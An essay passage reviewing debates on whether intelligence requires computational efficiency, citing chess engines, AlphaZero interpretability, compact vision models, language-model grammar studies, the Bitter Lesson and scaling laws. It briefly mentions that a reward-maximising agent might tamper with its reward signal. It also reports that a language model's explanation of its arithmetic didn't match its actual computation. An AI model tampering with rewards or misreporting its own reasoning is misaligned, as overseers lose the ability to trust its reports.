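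Other critics doubt that learning speed is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as only one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the series of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's definition, may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle. Chollet says that other definitions may be equally valid and that he wants his to be useful for designing tests.

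### Wang's definition

Pei Wang, whom Bennett cites, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his view, an intelligent system has finite memory and processing power, has to respond in time, and must be ready for tasks nobody planned for. By this definition, a program with enough time and memory to check every possibility isn't showing intelligence, because it never has to decide what to ignore.

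On this definition, the scarcity that Griffiths uses to explain human thought is part of intelligence, and Block's table would also be unintelligent even if somebody could build it, because its programmers would have prepared for everything.

But "insufficient" means insufficient for the problem, so even a very large computer can be short of resources. The largest data centre can't check every possible game of chess, so a program running there still has to decide which moves to examine. Wang's definition therefore requires some efficiency from every intelligent system, but it doesn't favour small machines over large ones.

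### Solutions that nobody can run

Unbounded-first researchers think we can understand a problem without knowing how to solve it efficiently. Their best example is a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which described how a machine could in principle play chess perfectly. The machine lists every possible continuation to the end of the game and scores each final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the score of the best move for the player whose turn it is. When it reaches the current position, it can pick the best move.

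Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. At a billion games a second, checking them all would take about 3×10¹⁰³ years. But this procedure does define what makes a move best, and it can be adapted to need far less computation. Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and replacing the game's final result with a rough score, based largely on the value of the remaining pieces. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used a much more developed form of this method.

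Like Shannon's machine, which looks ahead at an opponent's replies, Hutter's AIXI looks ahead at what might happen, but in a world whose rules it doesn't know. It weights each program that fits its observations by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. For each action, AIXI works out what rewards would follow under each program, assuming that it also chooses well later, and picks the action with the highest weighted average reward.

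Writing down AIXI's definition exposed some problems that faster hardware wouldn't solve. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it predicts, whereas a real computer is part of the world and can be damaged or altered. An agent built to maximise a reward signal might also learn to tamper with the signal instead of doing its task.

Nate Soares defended looking first for a solution that assumes unlimited computing power in a 2015 post for MIRI, a research institute concerned with making smarter-than-human AI safe. He argued that if researchers couldn't write a program to do something even with unlimited computing power, they are still confused about what they want it to do. On this view, finding such a solution removes the confusion, and making it efficient is a separate problem.

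This reply weakens the premise that understanding a problem means knowing how to solve it with little computation. Before Shannon's paper, a person could reasonably have wondered what a chess program should calculate. Shannon answered that question, although the calculation was too large to run. The reply doesn't affect the claims that developers can improve performance by adding computing power or that a high score leaves the method unclear.

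Marr accepted that exhaustive search could in principle serve as a theory of chess, but he thought the real interest was in the particular calculations people apply to the game. He has a point, because Shannon's ideal procedure defines a good move without explaining why a knight is usually stronger in the centre of the board, or how anyone could recognise a good move in three minutes. An efficiency-first researcher studying reasoning probably wants mostly to know how good answers can be recognised in limited time.

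The reply also does little for a laboratory that trains ever larger networks. Shannon's procedure takes a few lines to write down and is impossible to run. A language model is possible to run, but nobody can write down how it reaches its answers in a few lines. Cost and clarity are therefore different things, as these examples show:

| Solution | Resources to run it | Short explanation of how it solves the problem? |
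|---|---|---|
| Held–Karp on 15 cities | Very few | Yes |
| Shannon's perfect chess player | More than anyone could ever have | Yes |
| A small network distilled from a large one | Few | No |
| A leading language model | Many | No |

If somebody distilled a large model into one that reasoned equally well on a phone, software would become much more efficient, but researchers might understand reasoning no better than before. A strict limit on memory makes it harder for a network to succeed by memorising, so a small network probably has to rely on more general rules, but someone would still have to find those rules among billions of parameters. Anyone who wants an algorithm that explains reasoning needs one that people can state and check, as well as one that runs with little compute.

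### Part of the definition, or part of the price?

Wang and Chollet both treat some kind of efficiency as part of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats the two as separate. It defines the efficiency of learning as the useful structure a system gains, divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. A model that has stopped learning gains no structure, so its current efficiency is zero, but it hasn't lost its intelligence. Chollet would instead call the training procedure the intelligent system and the trained network a skill that it produced.

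For human-level reasoning, it makes more sense to treat energy and computation as resources a machine uses than as a measure of how well it reasons. If two machines gave the same answers to every new problem in the same time, one using 20 watts and the other a megawatt, most people would say that the second was more expensive to run, not that it reasoned worse. Block's table doesn't refute this, because nobody could build it at any price.

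Data is different, because sometimes there isn't any more to buy. An engineer who has to explain a new kind of fault may have only three examples of it. A system that needs 10,000 can't solve the problem unless its owners can simulate the fault or it has already learned something similar. The ability to reason about new problems therefore includes sample efficiency on those problems, but not the amount of text and computation used to acquire the ability, which is part of its cost.

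## What have expensive solutions taught in practice?

Building large systems for chess, vision and language has taught researchers a good deal about those problems when they could look inside a working system, or shrink it until they could follow what it was doing. Four cases suggest that a system's score teaches little by itself.

### Deep Blue's search

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its designers' slides from Hot Chips, a chip design conference, describe a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each containing 16 purpose-built chess chips. Together, the 480 chips examined an average of 200 million positions per second.

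Deep Blue combined Shannon's method of looking a few moves ahead with a shortcut called alpha–beta search. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining another. If it finds that the opponent could reply to the second move by winning the program's queen for nothing, it can reject that move without checking the other replies, because the move is already known to be worse than the first.

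Even Deep Blue, the most famous example of brute force, relied on some of the structure of chess. A chess position has about 40 legal moves, and Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. If it checked every move, it could look between six and seven turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately. If alpha–beta search worked perfectly, it could look nearly 13 turns ahead by examining the same number of positions.

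Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge. In notes on Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that it evaluated positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open line if the pawn blocking that line might soon capture an enemy pawn. According to Deep Blue's developers, this feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge thus came from people, so people could learn little by extracting it.

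Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine can play champion-level chess without being able to do anything else. The computer scientist Drew McDermott was among the many who had thought it required more. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted that a year earlier he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.

### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

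In *AI as Sport*, John McCarthy (1997) complained that competition had displaced science in computer chess. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", recalled the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the field's *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

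He listed three things that people do when they play chess and that programs would need for harder problems:

- People examine only the most promising moves. Early programs did too, but they sometimes discarded good ones, and from about 1969 programmers got better results by having the computer examine every move.
- People remember why a move failed. An early Soviet program rejected a move if a similar one had already failed in a parallel position. Later programs dropped this, and spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
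- People divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then consider how the parts affect each other. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. People would play it almost as well as normal chess, he thought, but the programs of 1997 couldn't have searched deeply.

According to a footnote, Deep Blue did discard some moves unexamined deep in its search. McCarthy (1989) had made a similar complaint about Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, in a draft paper, so he wasn't simply reacting to Kasparov's defeat. As a remedy, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move with every program running on the same design of machine.

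McCarthy said that computers needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to reach this level of play, and he took this as a measure of how little researchers understood. The comparison is fair if one counts the positions examined. But Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at three trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for a human brain. By that measure, Kasparov's brain did more computing than Deep Blue, although presumably not all of it was for chess.

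McCarthy was right that champion-level chess needs much less searching than Deep Blue did. Kasparov later wrote that a smartphone app can be stronger than Deep Blue, and a phone examines far fewer positions per second. McCarthy was less successful with Go, a board game with up to 361 moves in a position. He thought a strong program would have to divide the board into parts, and that nobody knew how to make computers do this well. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, though nobody had programmed it to divide the board. Researchers would have to examine the network to find out whether it had learned to do something similar, because the final score doesn't show this.

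### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, brought back the first of McCarthy's three methods. Its neural network identifies which moves in a position are worth examining and estimates who will win. A search then explores the most promising lines. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, less than a three-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. This didn't mean it used less computation, because each position had to pass through a large network. AlphaZero started with random parameters and no chess knowledge beyond the rules, and learned by playing against itself.

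AlphaZero, then, hadn't learned any strategy from people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) checked whether it had arrived at the same ideas as human players. They scored positions from 100,000 human games for familiar concepts, such as king safety or how freely the pieces can move. Some of the scoring formulas came from the chess program Stockfish, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

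Each of the network's 20 main layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers. For each concept and each layer, the researchers fitted a formula called a probe:

concept score ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the layer's numbers, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure pushes most of the weights to zero. If the formula also predicts the scores of positions not used in the fitting, the layer contains information about the concept in a simple form. For comparison, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to the raw board and to random scores.

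Many of the concepts were present in AlphaZero's network. After at least 64,000 training steps, a probe could account for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score from the tenth layer on. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next turn, so the network was calculating at least one move ahead before any search began. Many concepts began to appear after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run followed much the same course. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who would win depended mostly on which pieces each side had, and king safety became important later.

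The probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions that it rated too highly for White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's network apparently allows for such captures, while Stockfish's formula doesn't need to because Stockfish's search will find them.

According to the version published in 2022, nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded human-like play, so the overlap suggests that many human concepts reflect the game itself and aren't just habits that players have passed on. This finding about chess came from the probes, and AlphaZero's victories couldn't have shown it.

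McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe finds a correlation. A layer might contain something that is only correlated with king safety, and the rest of the network might not use it. Probes also failed for some concepts, especially ones about pawns, perhaps because a formula with few weights can't capture information spread over so many pieces. Probes are also limited to the concepts that researchers think to test.

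### New ideas for grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves.

For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that

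v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step of the line

where z⁺ is the network's numbers for the chosen line, z⁻ is the numbers for a worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Of the lists that passed, they took the one with the smallest weights in total, which leaves most of them at zero. The result is a candidate for whatever made the chosen line better. For some ideas, AlphaZero's plan was to prevent something, and the inequality ran the other way.

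Most candidates failed one of two tests. According to the 2023 preprint, the researchers first tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which initially chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the idea. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the survivors because positions from human games accounted for these ideas as well as positions from AlphaZero's games did. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

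The final test was on four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four ideas, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. The preprint gives the scores as percentages, from which the number of correct answers follows:

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
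|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But one of them improved by only one puzzle. There was also no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions, so the second set might have been easier, or the players might have got used to this kind of puzzle. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move. The published version appropriately says only that the results suggest an improvement.

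One puzzle shows what the players were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to that same square. Players have long known this trick, but the reason for it seemed new. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly weaker, so in one line White could sacrifice the queen several moves later, which would have lost without the advance.

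The players learned from examples, as chess students usually do, because nobody could state the ideas as rules. Schut and colleagues write that it is difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them. The closest they came was to map how each one relates to familiar concepts. One new concept, for instance, often went along with gaining space and recapturing pieces. By Marr's standard, this is far from a theory of chess, but it is more than anyone got from Deep Blue. It suggests that people can learn a machine's concepts even when nobody can write them down.

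### A vision model small enough to email

Researchers studied AlphaZero's network at its full size, but Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton shrank a large model before studying it. Their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, is about V4, a brain area partway between the first processing of an image and the recognition of objects.

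Researchers showed pictures to macaque monkeys and recorded which V4 neurons responded. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* describes how they then trained large networks to predict the responses, until these outperformed competing models by over 30 per cent. Next, they removed unnecessary parts and applied techniques like those that compress digital photographs. According to NPR's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026), the model shrank from 60 million variables to 10,000, a 6,000-fold reduction, and performed nearly as well. The laboratory reports a reduction of about 1,000-fold, possibly because it measures size differently.

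When the model had 10,000 variables, the researchers could work out what its units were doing. All the units began by breaking a picture down into simple features such as edges and colours, then specialised by combining these in different ways. Some responded to strong edges with many curves, like those in a display of apples and oranges. Others seemed to respond only to small dots. Cowley notes that primates are strongly drawn to eyes, which look rather like dots, but any link between this and the purpose of such neurons is a guess.

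Marr's worry that key decisions would be hidden among trivial ones applied here, since fewer than one in 1,000 of the variables were needed, but the team found them. It helped that they had an exact target and could check after each cut whether the model still predicted the neurons. Someone who wanted to shrink a language model without harming its reasoning would have no comparable way to check.

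Others had already tried compressing models to understand them. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, did so because models with hundreds of filters (small pattern detectors) were too hard to interpret. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* applied several compression methods to models of the human visual cortex. In two of the people studied, different methods gave better predictions for different areas. Researchers' conclusions about a brain area may therefore depend on how they compressed the model.

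Listing the pictures that excite a neuron also doesn't fully describe it. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a separate study of macaques, argues that many neurons in V4 respond to two features, one that raises their activity and another that lowers it.

Cowley thinks AI systems could probably be smaller and simpler yet interpret what they see better than they do now. The study is encouraging but doesn't establish this. The compact model predicts the responses of neurons in V4, which handles only one stage of seeing, and it can't recognise a cat. Dmitri Chklovskii, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told NPR that AI systems need to do more than shrink. He said people easily recognise a friend with a suntan and a new haircut, but AI systems struggle with such tasks even on supercomputers.

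### What language models show about grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar unless they are born knowing something about what grammars can be like. Steven Piantadosi, who with Cantlon has attributed human intelligence to greater capacity, claimed in *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023) that language models undermine this view, because they produce grammatical sentences without being given any rules of grammar. In his view, this shows that a general learning method can find grammar in text, and it makes the models serious candidates for theories of how language works.

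One reply is that the models had far more text than any child, and the BabyLM results suggest that they need it. Another is that a theory of human language should explain why people learn some kinds of language and not others, and that a model that learns both kinds equally well does not explain this. For example, no known language puts its word for "not" exactly four words after the verb, and many linguists think that no child would pick up such a rule naturally.

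In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model learns impossible languages as easily as English. They made these languages by altering English text, with changes ranging from random shuffles of the words to rules that depend on counting word positions. They trained GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, on each one. It had more trouble learning the impossible languages than ordinary English, which they took as a challenge to Chomsky's claim that such models learn both equally well.

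*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, a 2025 reply, draws the opposite conclusion. The critics note that the model learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. The hardest ones included random shuffles, but any learner would struggle with these because shuffling destroys the patterns that help to predict the next word. Their difficulty is therefore little evidence of whether the network learns as people do.

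Reversed text is a better test, because it is exactly as predictable as normal text. For two words, a and b, the probability of the pair is

P(a) × P(b given a) = P(b) × P(a given b)

and the same holds for texts of any length. A perfect predictor would therefore do equally well in both directions, so if a network finds one direction harder, the cause must be the network or the way somebody prepared the text.

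Results conflict on whether reversed text is harder for language models to learn. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small ended its training with an average error of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on the reversed version. But the researchers trained only one network on each kind of text, so they can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small learned English and Italian more easily in reverse.

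That study is also the broadest of these. It compared nine natural languages with six impossible versions of each. If the network learned as people do, the natural language should nearly always have been easier to learn. It was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The network did well on one kind of change, shuffling words only within a short stretch of text, where the natural version was easier in eight of the nine languages.

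On this evidence, GPT-2 small is a poor model of a child learning a language. That weakens Piantadosi's larger claim that language models are good theories of human language. It doesn't affect his narrower claim, because a system that learns English from text shows that English can be learned that way, whatever else the system can learn. GPT-2 small is also a small model, with 124 million parameters, about 1/40,000 of the number Patel gives for the leading models of 2026. Larger models might have more human-like preferences, or might learn impossible languages even more easily.

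### Inside a large language model

None of these experiments required looking inside the network. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model and used it to trace which internal features led to a given answer. Then they switched some of these features off, or swapped them for others, to see whether the answer changed as expected. This gives stronger evidence than McGrath's probes could, because it tests whether the model uses a feature.

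One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas that became active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". So at least in this case, the model combined two facts and wasn't just repeating a stored answer.

Another prompt was to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, with a carried 1. Its explanation didn't match its computation, so finding out how a model reaches an answer requires examining its internals.

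These are small pieces of reasoning. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours to understand. They also studied the substitute as much as the model itself, and the two don't always work the same way.

### Where the lessons came from

The table separates what each result showed by itself from what people learned by studying the system afterwards.

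| System | What the result alone showed | What later study added | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Champion-level chess doesn't need general intelligence | Little, since its chess knowledge came from people | How people pick out the few moves worth examining |
| AlphaZero | A program can master chess from the rules alone | It had found many human concepts, and probably some new ones | How to state the new ideas, and what most of the network does |
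| Models of V4 | A network can predict much of how V4 neurons respond | A tiny model does nearly as well, with units that specialise | Whether real neurons work the same way, and how the brain goes on to recognise objects |
| Language models | A general method can learn grammar, given enough text | How one model answers some short questions, and that a small one lacks human preferences | How children learn from so few words, and why human languages have the limits they do |

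The results in the second column each show that some method is enough for a task. That can be valuable, as McDermott found when a machine overturned what he had told his students. But it doesn't show which parts of the method matter or whether one that needs less computation would work, which is what an efficiency-first researcher wants to know.

The amount of computation a system used doesn't explain how much people learned from it. AlphaZero took an enormous amount to train, yet people learned more about chess from it than from Deep Blue, because it had found its own ideas and researchers had tools to extract them. Studying Block's lookup table, by contrast, would reveal only what its programmers already knew.

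High cost does make the research harder, though. Comparing nine languages with 54 altered versions takes at least 63 training runs, which is feasible with GPT-2 small. If each run used as much electricity as Grok 4's training, the experiment would need about 19,500 gigawatt-hours. Researchers who want to test one change at a time therefore have to work mostly with small systems and hope their findings also hold for large ones.

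Understanding a system also hasn't reliably let researchers replace it with one that needs less computation. Of these four cases, only the V4 study ended with a much smaller program that did nearly the same job, and the team needed the large model to build it. Nobody has yet turned what they found inside AlphaZero or a large language model into a compact algorithm that plays or reasons as well.

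## Why have methods that use more computation kept winning?

Researchers can design a compact reasoning algorithm from what people already know about thinking, rather than extract one from a large system. They have tried this for decades and have repeatedly lost to rivals who used simpler methods and more computation. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, calls this the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research.

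### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation, which makes a much more powerful machine affordable not long after a typical research project ends. He says most researchers work as if they will never have a faster computer. If that were true, adding human knowledge of the subject would be one of the only ways to improve a program. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, put the fall in price at about a hundredfold per decade since 1940. At that rate, the same budget buys ten times as much computation after five years.

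According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first, and researchers enjoy adding it, but progress later levels off and the knowledge can even get in the way. For example, a faster computer couldn't help an early chess program find a good move that its rules had already thrown out. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. Sutton adds that time spent on one approach can't be spent on the other, and that people become attached to the one they chose.

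Search and learning keep improving for longer as computation grows. With more computation, a search program can examine more possibilities and may find a better one, and a learning program can practise on more examples or games. Neither method requires the programmer to know the answer in advance.

Besides chess and Go, Sutton's examples are speech and vision. In the 1970s, the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for finding the words most likely to have produced a recording. The statistical methods used more computation and won. In vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, then replaced them with neural networks that learned what to look for.

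Sutton's argument is about general methods that can use more computation. It doesn't imply that a bigger system is always better, since a larger computer won't improve a program that can't use the extra power. He wants researchers to build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered. He writes that they should "stop trying to find simple ways to think about the contents of minds", because those contents are as complicated as the world.

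He does think the method of discovery could be simple. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as saying that the core of an AI might take "something like five pages of code". Byrnes also hopes for a simple core of intelligence, but he expects his algorithm to run on a gaming card, whereas a five-page program could still take a data centre years to run.

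### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, which developers have only moved to places where Sutton doesn't count it.

Designers can build their own knowledge into a network. Networks that label photographs are usually convolutional, which means they apply the same small pattern detectors all over the picture. This builds in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Brooks thinks a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

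Brooks says people also build knowledge into a network through its training data. In his example, a network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But a camera's reading of red changes with the light, and tens of millions of training pictures hadn't been enough for the network to learn how. Developers could collect and label more pictures until it did, but Brooks says this builds in knowledge just as much as programming the colour correction directly. Chip designers also use human analysis of a network to make it run on less power.

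Brooks therefore wants researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including people's work and electricity. He notes that a self-driving car's computers draw about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. He also doubts Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper, because growth in the number of operations a single chip can do had slowed.

Sutton doesn't seem to have answered Brooks directly, but he had already conceded part of the point in his essay. It says that modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain other invariances from the older methods. So both men accept some built-in structure. Convolution differs from a chess expert's rule about rooks, because it works for any kind of picture and doesn't stop a larger network from learning more.

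Six years later, Sutton moved closer to Brooks's view. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that nothing in the standard training method makes a network generalize well to new situations. When a network does generalize well, he said, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did. But he sees this as a reason to find a training method that produces good generalization automatically.

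Brooks's accounting is fairer than Sutton's, but he was too pessimistic about how long the growth could continue. He wrote in 2019 that only very large companies could afford to train many of the leading networks, and called this unsustainable. He was right about who would pay, but training runs have grown rapidly since then, and the results have kept investors interested.

### When knowledge wins

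Sutton picked his examples from fields where computation won, but Nielsen points out that it didn't win in others. Better mathematics has sped up the factoring of large whole numbers far more than faster chips have, and people program pocket calculators with explicit rules for arithmetic instead of training neural networks to do it.

Even in AI, Sutton claims only that general methods win "ultimately", and Nielsen objects that this could mean five years or a hundred. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. A researcher who wants results within a decade may therefore do best by combining human knowledge with computation.

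Nielsen also quotes physicists and AI researchers who found that neural networks were nearly hopeless at some problems in particle physics until people built in the symmetries of the equations. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested to him that Sutton's lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This useful rule implies that general methods should do well at reasoning, because nobody has a mathematical theory of reasoning to build in. If somebody found one, general methods could lose their advantage.

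### Are language models an example?

Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of ever larger language models, but Sutton isn't sure they fit. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation but also a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects them to run short of such data and lose to systems that learn from experience by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. If he is right, language models will be another case of human knowledge that helped for a while.

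Patel suggested a compromise in which developers train a model on human text first and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could have started from human knowledge in every earlier case too, and that in practice doing so had always turned out badly. He thinks people get locked into the approach they started with, though he admitted this was speculation.

In a later essay, Patel borrows Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels. Patel argues that coal and oil weren't a dead end, even though they will run out, because nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He also mentions AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and still became better than any person, although AlphaZero later did better without human games.

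Sutton can't yet show that his alternative works at scale. In his 2026 lecture, he described a design called OaK, in which a program keeps setting itself small problems, as a baby does with a new toy, and learns from solving them. According to The Tech, he said he had no large examples because OaK needs a network that can keep learning without losing what it already knows, and nobody has a reliable way to build one.

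He also claims less for his lesson than some of his followers do. He told Patel that it is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not apply to the next 70 years.

### What a scaling law promises

A historical pattern can't tell a developer how much a particular increase in computation will achieve. Scaling laws can, at least for the task of predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted formulas that linked a model's error to its size and the length of its training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then produced the Chinchilla formula that Patel used in his argument about data:

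L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token. E is the part of that error that even a perfect predictor couldn't avoid, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The other two terms shrink as the model (N) and its training text (D) grow. The researchers chose the constants to fit the results of over 400 training runs.

With α at 0.34, making a model ten times larger divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.19, which leaves 46 per cent of its original value. A second tenfold increase leaves 21 per cent, and a third leaves 10 per cent. Each step removes the same proportion of what remains, so progress is predictable. But the reductions get smaller, at 54, 25 and 11 per cent of the original term, even though each step needs a model ten times as large as the last.

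Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants by reading the original data points off a published chart. The original formula fitted those points badly, partly because the original team had rounded the constants and partly because its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected α is nearly the same, at 0.35, but β rises from 0.28 to 0.37 and E from 1.69 to 1.82. With the new constants, an infinitely large model would cut the data needed by a factor of about 7 rather than 8.5, which slightly strengthens Patel's case that size can't make up for inefficient learning.

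The table applies the corrected formula to a model the size of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built to test its findings, and to two larger models. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes 100 times the computation. The last column converts each model's error into the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

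| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training computation (FLOP) | Error above the minimum | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6×10²³ | 0.157 | 7.2 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6×10²⁵ | 0.069 | 6.6 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6×10²⁷ | 0.030 | 6.3 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 0 | 6.2 |

Training the largest finite model in the table would take about 12 times as much computation as training Grok 4, but by this measure its predictions would be only a little less uncertain than the smallest model's. It could still reason much better, because most tokens in ordinary text are either easy or impossible to guess, and the few that require reasoning hardly affect the average. The formula predicts that average, but not which abilities come with it.

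Hoffmann's team also showed that a larger model isn't necessarily better. Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text, while Hoffmann's implied that both should grow about 3.2 times. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion and was trained on much more text, using about the same amount of computation, and it predicted all 19 kinds of text in one comparison better than Gopher did. Developers had been wasting computation on models that were too large, and discovering this was a gain in software efficiency.

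The main findings have held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but that this made no meaningful difference. Marin Community's *About Delphi* (2026), which describes an openly available set of models, cites a scaling law that its developers extrapolated 300 times beyond the runs they fitted it to. Still, Hoffmann's team saw its own trend bend slightly at the larger sizes, so forecasts from very small models can be wrong.

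### A test designed to reward efficiency

A model can get better at predicting text partly by memorising more of it. Chollet published ARC-AGI in 2019 to test something closer to his efficiency-based definition of intelligence. A puzzle in the first version usually shows three to five pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to reflect each shape in a red line, for example. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer.

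Knoop and Chollet, who later founded the ARC Prize competition, say they kept the final puzzles secret and limited contestants' computing power so that memory and brute force wouldn't be enough. Brute force still did better than one might expect. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 19 per cent by searching through short programs made from a fixed list of operations. Knoop and Chollet report that a combination of such programs could solve nearly half the puzzles. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, scored zero.

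In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt scored 43 per cent on a public version of the test by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checking each against the examples. His score rose by about the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. Knoop calculated that beating the test this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. That is nearly 16 more doublings, each adding about 2.7 percentage points if beating the test means scoring the 85 per cent required for the contest's grand prize. Knoop accepted that a large enough data centre could beat the test this way, but denied that the result would be general intelligence.

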